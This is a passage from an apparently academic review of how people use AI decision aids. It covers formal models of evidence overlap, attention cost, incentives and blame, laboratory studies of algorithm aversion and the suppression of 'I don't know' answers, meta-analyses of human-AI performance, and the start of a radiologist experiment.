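The behavioural penalty is the average distance between the user's answer and the ideal user's answer. Assistance does harm when the penalty is larger than the marginal value. For the patient whose finding was already in the score, moving from 25% to the correct 40% has a value of (0.40 − 0.25)², or about 0.02. Answering 67% gives a penalty of (0.67 − 0.40)², or 0.07, so the doctor's estimate is worse than it was without the system. For the distrustful doctor, the value is 0.17 and the penalty 0.05. She withholds treatment either way, but the system brings her estimate closer to the truth. Averaging these values and penalties over all patients gives the two terms in the equation.

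### Low, intermediate and high overlap

Amin and colleagues built a model to find out when the penalty outweighs the value. In it, a person estimates a number, such as the severity of an illness, from many small cues, each of which is the true number plus random noise. The person and the system each get some of the cues and average them. The overlap, λ, is the share of the system's cues that the person also has. The person doesn't know that any cues are shared, so she weights each average by the number of cues behind it and counts every shared cue twice.

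Suppose that a doctor has 10 cues, that general knowledge about such patients is worth another 10, and that she already has two-thirds of the system's cues. The model's formulas then give these average squared errors, multiplied by 1,000:

| System's cues (shared with doctor) | Doctor alone | System alone | Doctor with system, ignoring overlap | Ideal user with system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2) | 50.0 | 76.9 | 51.0 | 49.1 |
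| 9 (6) | 50.0 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 46.2 |
| 12 (8) | 50.0 | 45.5 | 46.9 | 43.8 |

The weakest system makes the doctor slightly worse, because it gives her one new cue but she counts two old ones twice. With the nine-cue system, she does better than either she or the system does alone. The 12-cue system does better alone than she does with its help.

This is the intermediate regime, in which weak systems do harm, stronger ones help, and still stronger ones do best alone. It begins at an overlap of one half. For a very weak system, the gain from a new cue is about the same size as the harm from counting an old one twice, so whether the system helps depends on which kind of cue is more common. When the overlap is below one half, assistance always improves on the doctor alone, although a strong enough system still does better without her.

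With high overlap, the doctor using the system is never the best of the three options. Suppose that she and the system have 10 cues each and share nine. Either alone has an error of 50.0, but when she uses the system her error rises to 53.3. The high regime begins at

½ + τ_H / (2(τ_0 + τ_H))

where τ_H is the precision of the doctor's information and τ_0 that of the general knowledge. These are equal in the example, so the boundary is 75%. It would be higher if less were known about patients in general. The harm is real but fairly small: even if the doctor already had every one of the system's cues, her error in this example would rise by at most an eighth.

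Amin and colleagues conclude that as systems improve, they will eventually do better alone than with a person using them, unless people learn to use them better. An ideal user would never do worse than the system alone, so this conclusion depends on the doctor continuing to make the same mistake. It also depends on the overlap staying roughly constant, as it would if better systems drew more cues at random from the same pool. A new type of scan could reduce the overlap, and so could a doctor who stopped checking what the system already covers.

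### How far the model applies

For convenience, the model assumes that the noise is normally distributed and independent from one cue to the next, and that the answer is a number rather than a choice between treating and not treating. It also assumes that the doctor knows exactly how accurate she and the system are, and that she misjudges only the overlap.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, relaxes some of these assumptions. It models yes-or-no decisions by users who may be partly aware of the overlap and may give the system too much or too little weight. If a user ignores the overlap, a weak system can harm her once overlap passes 50% when she gives it full weight, but only above 75% when she gives it half weight. Low trust therefore protects her from a weak, redundant system but also reduces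 what she gains from a strong one. When both answers are equally likely beforehand, the high-overlap regime shrinks to complete overlap alone, but it widens again when one answer is more likely. Implementers therefore can't apply the 75% boundary from this example elsewhere.

Kong and colleagues also used existing data to estimate the overlap for 315 online workers, who had answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning before and after seeing an AI's answer. The overlap was about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for a smaller Llama model, far below the level at which Kong and colleagues' model predicts harm. The workers gave the AI only about 29% of the weight that an ideal user would, yet their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The data also ruled out the assumption that people ignore overlap completely. The measurements are coarse because workers could report only three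 levels of confidence, and quiz questions are a poor guide to a hospital where a doctor and software examine the same scan.

Both models assume that the system passes on everything its evidence implies. A tool that shows only a yes-or-no flag gives its user much less information. By contrast, a doctor who can see which facts produced a score can check whether her own finding was among them, which users in either model cannot do. Amin and colleagues leave repeated use, in which people might gradually learn about the overlap, to future work. Neither model includes the effort of reading a score or the fear of being blamed for departing from it.

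## Models of effort, incentives and blame

Reading scores takes effort, and staff don't always want exactly what the organisation wants. They get tired, have other files waiting and may have to explain their mistakes to a manager. Someone who combines a prediction with her own evidence perfectly can still serve the organisation badly if she bears the effort or the blame herself.

### Attention as a cost

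Rational inattention, a theory that began with the economist Christopher Sims, treats attention as something people buy. They keep learning about a case until more information would cost them more than it is worth. Most models measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p, this is:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when the answer is certain and highest when p is 50%. The cost of attention is the expected fall in entropy multiplied by a unit cost, λ.

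*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) uses this theory to study a person, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat, who gains one point for a right decision and nothing for a wrong one. The doctor examines a patient only if the initial probability of illness lies between 1/(e^(1/λ) + 1) and e^(1/λ)/(e^(1/λ) + 1), and her accuracy then equals the upper limit. If λ is 0.72, the limits are 20% and 80%, so she examines patients who have a 30% chance of being ill and decides correctly for 80% of them.

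In the basic model, the machine rules out illness with certainty for some patients and leaves the others in doubt, and the doctor gets this information without effort. Suppose 90 of 300 patients are ill and the machine clears 150 of the healthy ones, leaving 150 with a 60% chance of illness. By the model's formulas, the doctor alone would leave 50 ill patients untreated and treat 10 healthy ones. With the machine, she would leave 10 ill patients untreated and treat 20 healthy ones. Her mistakes fall from 60 to 30, but needless treatments double, because most of the patients she still has to examine are ill and so she is more inclined to treat them. A hospital that tracked only complaints about needless treatment would think the machine had made her decisions worse.

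Her effort falls by about 22% in this example. If she is busier and λ is 0.91, her effort rises by about 14%. At a λ of 1.44, she would not examine anyone without the machine, because a 30% chance of illness would be too low to justify the effort. With the machine, she would examine the 150 doubtful patients. *Human and Machine* gives time pressure and multitasking as examples of what can put a person in this position. An organisation that buys a tool to relieve its most overworked staff may therefore find that they work harder, though they also make better decisions.

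Overall accuracy never falls in this model. If it fell in a real task with two possible answers, either the model would be wrong or people would be misreading the output, for example by counting shared evidence twice. The prediction about effort is easier to test separately. Researchers could assign deadlines at random and time each decision with and without the machine. If the people under most pressure never put in extra effort, that would count against the model.

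### How accurate advice can stop useful checking

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, extend the guarantee to every decision with two states of the world, whatever the available actions and their payoffs. They measure decision quality without subtracting the effort involved, and they allow a broad class of measures of that effort, including the entropy-based one. With two states there is only one distinction to draw, so advice can change how sure the doctor is that a patient is ill but can't turn her attention to a different distinction.

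It can with three states, as their treatment example shows. Of every 1,000 patients, 100 are severely ill and gain 3 points each from treatment, 300 are mildly ill and gain 1, and 600 have a condition that makes treatment harmful and lose 3. Treating everyone would do more harm than good, so a doctor without a tool examines patients before deciding. The doctor then gets a tool that identifies every severe case without error but cannot tell the other two groups apart.

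| Patients | Points per patient treated | Treated without the tool | Treated with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severely ill | +3 | 86 | 100 |
| 300 mildly ill | +1 | 133 | 0 |
| 600 harmed by treatment | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Total points | | 364 | 300 |

The doctor treats the 100 severe cases straight away. Treatment would harm two in three of the other 900 patients and help the rest only a little, so examining them to tell them apart is no longer worth the effort. She sends them all home untreated. Before she had the tool, the chance of finding a severe case made the examinations worthwhile, and they also turned up many mild cases. The total benefit to patients falls by 17.6%, even though the tool is never wrong and the doctor understands it perfectly.

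Her effort without the tool was equivalent to 244 points, so after subtracting effort, the tool raises her total from 120 points to 300. Whether the hospital loses depends on what happens to the effort she saves. If it was paid time that she now spends on other patients, the hospital may gain too. If it was concentration that nobody else could see or use, the patients have lost 64 points and the hospital has gained nothing in return.

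Chen and colleagues show that the loss persists when the numbers change slightly, but other decisions are safer. Correct advice never lowers average quality when people sort cases into three categories and attention has the entropy-based cost. With four categories, it can. In their triage example, three urgent categories are worth 30 points each and a routine one is worth 5. Advice that a case is probably routine draws attention away from the distinctions between urgent categories, but quality falls by only about 0.6%.

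Somewhat better information can therefore be worse than none, even when perfect information would be best. In another of the paper's examples, decision quality is 5.36 with no advice, 4.42 with coarse advice and 5.72 when the advice reveals everything. A hospital could check for this effect by recording follow-up tests as well as final decisions. In the treatment example, the effect would appear as fewer tests for patients whom the tool does not identify as severe, and worse treatment for mildly ill patients. If their treatment got worse while testing stayed the same, something else would have to be the cause.

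Explanations also affect how much effort it takes to check an AI's prediction. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and they found situations in which explanations reduced overreliance. They suggest that some studies found no benefit partly because the explanations did not make the prediction much easier to verify. This account can be tested, since it implies that an explanation as hard to check as the original problem should leave overreliance unchanged.

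Explanations may have drawbacks even when they work. In the model in *Beyond the Black Box*, fuller explanations improve accuracy by reducing overreliance, but they also increase underreliance and can add to the burden on a user who is short of time and doubts the machine. Chen and colleagues prove that advice that is easier to interpret can lower decision quality, because users absorb it and stop looking for other information.

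### When a better tool reduces effort

An organisation can change how much its staff gain from checking. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) depends on the work of another (the agent) whose interests differ. The principal chooses whether a person or an AI makes the final decision. The AI's choices fit the principal's aims more closely, but the person will make the effort to learn about the options only if she has a reason to.

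An example simpler than their model shows the trade-off. A tool gives the right answer on 80% of claims, and a caseworker who reads the file is always right. Being right is worth £10 to her, and reading a file costs her the equivalent of £1.50 in effort. Reading gives her a 20% chance of correcting a mistake, which is worth £2 on average, so she reads. The office then buys a tool that is right 90% of the time. Reading is now worth only £1 to her, so she stops, and the share of right decisions falls from 100% to 90%. If each mistake costs the office £100, the office would have wanted her to keep reading.

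This result is consistent with the guarantee that Chen and colleagues proved, even though the claim has only two possible states, correct or wrong. Their guarantee assumes that people can check as much or as little as they like, and that the effort required depends on how much uncertainty they remove. The caseworker must either read the whole file, which takes a fixed amount of effort, or not check at all. When checking is all or nothing, as it often is in an office, a better tool can lower decision quality even with two states.

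Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation that wants effort from its staff is more likely to give them the final say, to invest less in the AI's reliability, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased. Choosing a worse tool makes more sense when effort is hard to observe. If the organisation can see whether staff read the files, it can reward them for doing so instead. The account predicts that people will spend less time on each case when they know that a tool is more accurate, and an experiment with professional recruiters tested this prediction. The account would be wrong if effort responded to neither the tool's accuracy nor who has the final say.

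### The personal cost of an override

People may also follow a tool because disagreeing with it is risky for them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who must either release a defendant or detain him. Detaining someone who would have caused no trouble costs society c₁. Releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear costs c₂. The judge bears a further personal cost, Δ, if a release goes wrong after the tool had recommended detention. When the tool recommends detention, she releases the defendant only if her estimate of the risk is no higher than:

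c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

Suppose c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 3. A judge who faced no personal penalty (Δ = 0) would release anyone with a risk of 25% or less. If Δ is 6, the limit falls to 10%, and she detains people with risks between 10% and 25% even though she believes it would be better to release them. Her beliefs are correct, so training her to understand the tool would not help.

The extra cost Δ could come from institutions. Doctors facing a malpractice claim have to show that they followed accepted practice, which is harder after departing from a recommendation. A needless detention attracts less attention because the error usually stays hidden. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, could also produce the extra cost. If the judge treats the recommended action as her reference point and losses count k times as much as gains, then Δ equals (k − 1) × c₂.

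McLaughlin and Spiess propose letting the tool make no recommendation when it is unsure. In one of their examples, the judge and the tool each see a different number, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the defendant will cause trouble if the two add up to 1 or more. At first the tool recommends detention whenever its number is above one half. Under the alternative, it says "don't know" for the middle third of its range. With the costs used above, the average social losses per 1,000 defendants are:

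| What the judge receives | No personal cost | Personal cost of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 375 | 375 |
| "Release" or "detain" | 188 | 199 |
| "Release", "detain" or "don't know" | 125 | 130 |

The neutral option helps the worried judge more, by 69 points against 63, but only about 6 of her 69 points come from relieving her worry. The rest come from the extra information in a third category. Fear of blame does limited damage here because the tool supplies half of the relevant information. Even a judge who never dared to override a detention recommendation would lose 219 points, far fewer than with no tool. When a tool adds little to what the judge already knows, the distortion from fear of blame can outweigh the tool's benefit. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every recommendation policy is worse than giving no recommendations.

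A similar remedy works for tools that show a full risk score. The designer hides scores near the decision threshold, where they help least but may still sway the judge by implying a recommendation. A user who feels no pressure to follow the tool would lose useful information, so the remedy makes sense only once the organisation has evidence of that pressure. It could also backfire if the judge wants to follow the tool for good reasons. If her priorities differ from the organisation's, pressure to comply may improve decisions.

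Researchers could test the model by showing two groups of judges the same score and giving only one group an explicit recommendation. If the two groups decided alike, the recommendation would have no effect beyond the information it conveys. Bail records from Kentucky allow something close to this comparison. Varying whether anyone reviews the decisions would help to separate loss aversion from fear of an audit, since only loss aversion should persist when no one is watching.

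### Blame without control

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, following the tool protects the judge. *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), describes how the person nearest to an automated system can instead take the blame for its failure, although she had little control over it, while the technology keeps its reputation. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. Afterwards, much of the attention went to the operators' errors.

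How a judge responds to a tool depends on what she expects to be blamed for. If she expects blame only for overrides that turn out badly, she will follow the tool. If she expects blame for every release that turns out badly, whatever the tool recommended, she will become more cautious and detain some people whom the tool would release. An organisation can't tell which is happening from a rise in total detentions alone. It has to look separately at the cases in which the tool recommended release.

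To judge whether blame matches control, one needs a measure of control. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2020) proposed one in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. In its simplest form, a person's share of responsibility is:

H(decision | tool's output) / H(decision)

The denominator is the uncertainty about the final decision before anyone has seen the tool's output. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the output is known, which only the person's contribution can remove. Her share is zero if the output always determines the decision, and 100% if the output gives no information about what she will decide.

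In the invented benefit office, staff who checked every flag and also read the other files had a share of about 43%. Those who checked only the flags had 27%, and those who accepted every flag had none, even though a person formally made all 1,000 decisions. Legal rules often require human involvement without specifying how much. Meyer notes that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and that there are calls for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons. Douer and Meyer argued that such policies can mislead, because a person's share may be small even when she performs major functions.

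The measure captures influence, which isn't always useful. Staff who tossed a coin over each flagged claim and paid all the others would have a share of 37%, more than colleagues who read every flagged file and judged it correctly. A low share also doesn't excuse someone who could have checked and chose not to. An auditor would need to look at the quality of the decisions and the time staff had to make them.

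ResQu predicts that people who use a tool sensibly will have a smaller share of responsibility as the tool becomes more accurate relative to them. *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2021) tested this in two laboratory experiments. The predictions correlated strongly with participants' actual influence and with how responsible they felt. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a good system. They relied on it too little and took on more responsibility than they should have.

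Those experiments measured how responsible participants felt, while Elish's argument concerns blame from others. Her cases show that people with little control can be blamed, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often this happens. Researchers could give readers accounts of the same accident that differ only in how much control the operator had. If readers blamed the operator in proportion to that control, there would be no moral crumple zone.

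## Laboratory experiments on taking advice from algorithms

Laboratory experiments measure how a person responds to a tool, whereas the models of effort and blame start from an assumed response and are used to work out its consequences. The experiments usually follow a design called the judge-advisor system, in which a participant makes an estimate, sees advice, and may then revise the estimate.

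### Measuring the weight of advice

The weight of advice is how far the participant moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance she could have moved:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph and then advised everyone that it was 163 pounds. A participant who changed her guess from 143 to 152 pounds moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so she gave the advice a weight of 45%. This measure is 0% for someone who ignores the advice and 100% for someone who adopts it.

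The ideal weight depends on how accurate the adviser is. If the adviser is another participant picked at random, the best policy is generally to average the two guesses, giving the advice a weight of 50%. In earlier research, people moved only 30% to 35% of the way toward the advice. Since people discount advice from humans too, a low weight on an algorithm's advice does not by itself show distrust of algorithms. To show that, researchers also need to know how the same people treat the same advice when it comes from a person.

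An average weight of 45% could mean that everyone moved almost halfway towards the advice, or that 45% of people copied it and the rest ignored it. In the photograph experiment, the standard deviation was about 37 percentage points, so individuals differed a great deal. The formula is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, because the distance between them is zero.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

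*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 people. In three of them, participants used application files to forecast how well MBA students had done on their course. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Before the main task, some participants made practice forecasts, some saw the model's forecasts, some did both, and some did neither. Those who made or saw forecasts also learned the right answers. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own but in one study someone else's.

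The human forecasters' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students, and nearly twice as large for the airlines. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had seen none of its forecasts, although in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Dietvorst and colleagues named this behaviour algorithm aversion: choosing human judgement over an algorithm that performs at least as well.

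Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. The researchers had described it as sophisticated, and participants then saw it miss students' true ranks by about 23 percentiles on average. But participants' own forecasts missed by about 27, and seeing these larger errors did little to reduce their confidence in themselves. In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.38 by betting on themselves and $1.78 by betting on the model, out of a possible $10. Choosing themselves was therefore a mistake, but it cost only about 40 cents on average.

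Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference, which they called algorithm appreciation. They gave all participants identical advice, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In the photograph experiment, participants gave the advice a weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. The weights were 37% and 21% for forecasts of pop songs' chart positions, and 38% and 26% for predictions of whether one stranger would find another attractive. When 119 researchers were asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, they expected the reverse, with human advice getting 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's.

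The two results are compatible because the participants had different experience and faced different choices. Logg and colleagues' participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants who had not seen the model's forecasts either preferred it or were indifferent. People also overrate themselves more than they overrate strangers. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing any past forecasts, 88% of people bet on the model over another participant, but only 66% did so over themselves.

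The bet was also all or nothing, whereas users of decision support can usually accept part of the advice. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst et al., 2016) reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of 118 experiments, suggests that much of the conflict in the literature arises because people accept algorithmic support, sometimes too readily, but resist handing over the decision. The review also found more resistance in social and moral tasks than in analytical ones, though the attraction experiment does not fit that pattern well.

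People may have no general preference between humans and algorithms. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally when offered a simple choice between the two in a variety of settings. After learning something about the algorithm, many shifted towards it, though many others did not.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still use too little of it. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that an algorithm had based it on the guesses of 314 people. The first group gave the advice 24% weight, when the ideal was 50%. The second gave it 34%, when the ideal was close to 100%. Experience with an adviser helps. In the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, 89 people worked with seven artificial advisers of differing quality and adapted to each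 one, but still used the advice less than they could have.

These results mean that staff who welcome a tool at first may turn against it once they see it make mistakes. Publishing figures that show the tool outperforming staff may not prevent this, because most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better.

### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

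Participants in these experiments had to give an estimate, but a caseworker can often say she does not know and ask for more information. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether access to AI changes how often people say they don't know. Everyone received the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them.

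The researchers picked details that online text seldom mentions, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. In experiment 1a, participants could ask the live model each question, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. From experiment 1b onwards, those who asked for help saw one of three recorded answers instead. In experiment 4, an answer appeared beside every question, whether or not participants wanted it. In experiments 2 to 4, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. Answering "I don't know" did not affect their pay.

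| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
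| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When AI was available, people almost never answered "I don't know". The share of correct answers also fell, so some people must have got questions wrong that they would have got right without AI. In experiment 2, the only one of the five that measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake. Asking about confidence may have encouraged guessing, which would explain why so few people in that experiment said "I don't know" even without AI.

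When nothing was at stake, there was no penalty for guessing, so the paid conditions are a better test. In those conditions, someone who wants to earn as much as possible should answer only if she thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong. Under the payment rule in experiment 3, a participant who wrote "I don't know" for all six questions would have lost nothing, while the average participant would have lost about 3 cents without AI and about 36 cents with it.

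Payment helped a little. Paid participants asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in experiment 3) and, when they had AI, gave more correct answers. Payment also raised "I don't know" answers among AI users from 2% to 8% in experiment 3 and from 1% to 7% in experiment 4, but not detectably in experiment 2, where the researchers explained the payments only once, at the start. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people more willing to say "I don't know", and that access to AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments supported the second prediction. Payment and AI acted largely independently, and AI had a far larger effect than payment.

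Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that, because the advice was usually wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation. Participants had no obvious way to know that the researchers had chosen questions on which this model failed. Three leading models that the researchers also tried often correctly answered every question but the hardest, so participants used to such models could reasonably have trusted this one. But participants who were sure that the advice was probably right would have had no reason to behave differently when money was at stake. Payment did change behaviour, so at least some participants seem to have had doubts that they ignored when no money was at stake.

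The experiments show that people can lose the habit of withholding an answer, and that small payments only partly restore it. They don't show what happens when the advice is usually right, as it would be from any tool worth buying, or when a mistake costs more than 10 cents.

### Explanations, source evidence and forced thinking

One remedy is to tell people how accurate the advice is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying, with advice from an AI. When the AI was poor and nobody told them so, they did worse than they would have alone, partly because they expected too much of it. Their performance recovered once they learned how accurate it was. A good AI helped them whether or not they knew its accuracy. Telling people takes little effort, but the organisation has to know how accurate the tool is on its own cases,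 and buyers of the Epic sepsis model often did not.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, involving 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. It also cites other work which found that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

Users can check an AI's advice against its sources if they are shown them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 online workers to assess eight claims of the kind fact-checkers investigate. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open the two documents behind the verdict. Some also received a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do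 more research. Participants rated the documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. Those given a written explanation used the documents less, but turned to them when the explanation seemed flawed. People who trusted the AI less relied on the documents more.

That is encouraging, but every participant could open the documents, so the experiment did not measure how many wrong verdicts people would have accepted without them. Convenience probably matters too. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which answers that listed sources reduced overreliance, although participants opened a link only 22% to 28% of the time. Just seeing a respectable link may have influenced them. The researchers had vetted those sources, but a link to a poor source could be just as reassuring.

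Cognitive forcing, a stronger measure, interrupts automatic acceptance, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's or consider why the AI might be wrong. According to *AI Watchdog*, it reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They failed particularly among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably the people such methods are for. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which the most effective interventions were often the ones that users found frustrating or cumbersome. If an office requires such a step on every file, staff may soon type anything to get past it.

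In the judge-advisor system, participants must commit to an estimate before they see any advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with separate steps and four showed the case and the advice together (some did both). Many workplace tools show the score as soon as the file opens, so staff who use them may well be more inclined to accept wrong advice than these experiments suggest.

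No intervention improves appropriate reliance in every setting. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which an intervention improved it, five in which an intervention made it worse, and six with no clear effect.

### Averages across many experiments

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is the broadest test of whether people working with AI outperform either one alone. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, containing 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. To put accuracy, errors and quality ratings on one scale, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the pooled standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

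People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, though they fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two did better alone. One of the included papers illustrates both results. Its participants identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 73% accurate. They would have done better still by accepting every answer the AI gave. In the same paper, people classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the help of an AI that was also 73% accurate.

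The bird and review experiments fit the general pattern. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. On tasks with a fixed set of options, which include most uses of risk scores, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. On tasks such as writing, it did better by 0.19, although that gain could have been due to chance. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

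Part of the shortfall may come from the method. If a person and an AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in a given experiment does so partly by chance, so the higher score is a slightly inflated benchmark. This is unlikely to account for a gap of 0.54. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular tool.

The October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern for generative AI. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, but only 171 of these comparisons, from 54 experiments, include the AI working alone. Gains over unaided people were larger in studies that gave explanations, which was not the case in the 2024 analysis. Gains were also larger in studies that gave the person and the AI separate parts of the work, and in those studies the combination came closer to outperforming the better of the two alone.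 Both kinds of study may differ from the rest in other ways, so these results are worth testing in further experiments but do not establish that explanations caused the gains. In both analyses, small experiments tended to report larger gains over unaided people, which may mean that some disappointing results remain unpublished.

AI agents carried out nearly all of the update, from searching the literature to extracting figures. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI from a different developer agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose data it checked.

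### Limits of the laboratory

Many participants are online workers who earn a small fee for a short task. In the 2026 update, such workers gained less from AI than other participants did, so experiments that rely on them may understate what motivated staff would gain. They also have no reputation to protect. A participant who overrides good advice loses a few cents and does not have to explain the decision to a manager, so these experiments cannot show how strongly fear of blame pushes people towards or away from a recommendation. Participants also have no colleagues to warn them that the tool is unreliable on a certain type of case.

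The experimenter also decides how often the advice is wrong. In seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the researchers used prepared answers instead of a working AI. Researchers need plenty of wrong advice to measure how people respond to it. If a tool were wrong once in 50 cases, a participant who saw 20 cases would probably never see an error. But frequent errors may make participants suspicious, whereas a caseworker who has seen hundreds of correct flags may have stopped looking for wrong ones. A rate of overreliance measured at one error rate therefore may not hold at another.

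Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Raees and Papangelis found three competing views of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies. Some researchers use the usual counts of overreliance and underreliance, while others assess whether people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. The choice of measure can change how a tool is judged. Suppose the advice is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. One participant accepts all of it and scores 80. Another rejects 10 of the wrong answers but also 10 of the right ones, and scores 80 as well. They are equally accurate, but the second shows less overreliance, having accepted only 10 of the 20 wrong answers. The first probably finished sooner, so an employer who pays by the hour might prefer that participant's approach.

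## Experiments with professionals

People who judge hotel reviews for a small fee have little to go on besides the AI's advice. Radiologists have years of training and have seen thousands of similar cases, so they ought to be better at noticing when a tool is wrong. Several experiments have tested whether professionals do notice these errors more often, but most are small because professionals' time is expensive.

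### Chest X-rays with and without predictions

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients of Stanford University's health system. They varied what the radiologists saw: the patient's chest X-ray alone, the X-ray with an algorithm's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or the X-ray with both the predictions and the history.

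Every radiologist worked on all four versions, because radiologists differ widely in skill and comparing separate groups would have required a very large sample. Most read 60 different patients, 15 in each version. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in every version, over four sessions at least two weeks apart to give them time to forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the predictions and then again with them. The repeated readings show how a prediction changes a radiologist's judgement of the same patient.

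The algorithm, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. It gave a probability for each possible abnormality. The radiologists did the same, and also said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, and doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients they already suspect of having an abnormality. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least 10 years' experience, to read every case. The researchers counted an abnormality as present if the specialists' average probability estimate was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with that panel, which could be wrong. The main results held under several other standards, including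 one that kept only the cases on which the panel gave a clear answer.

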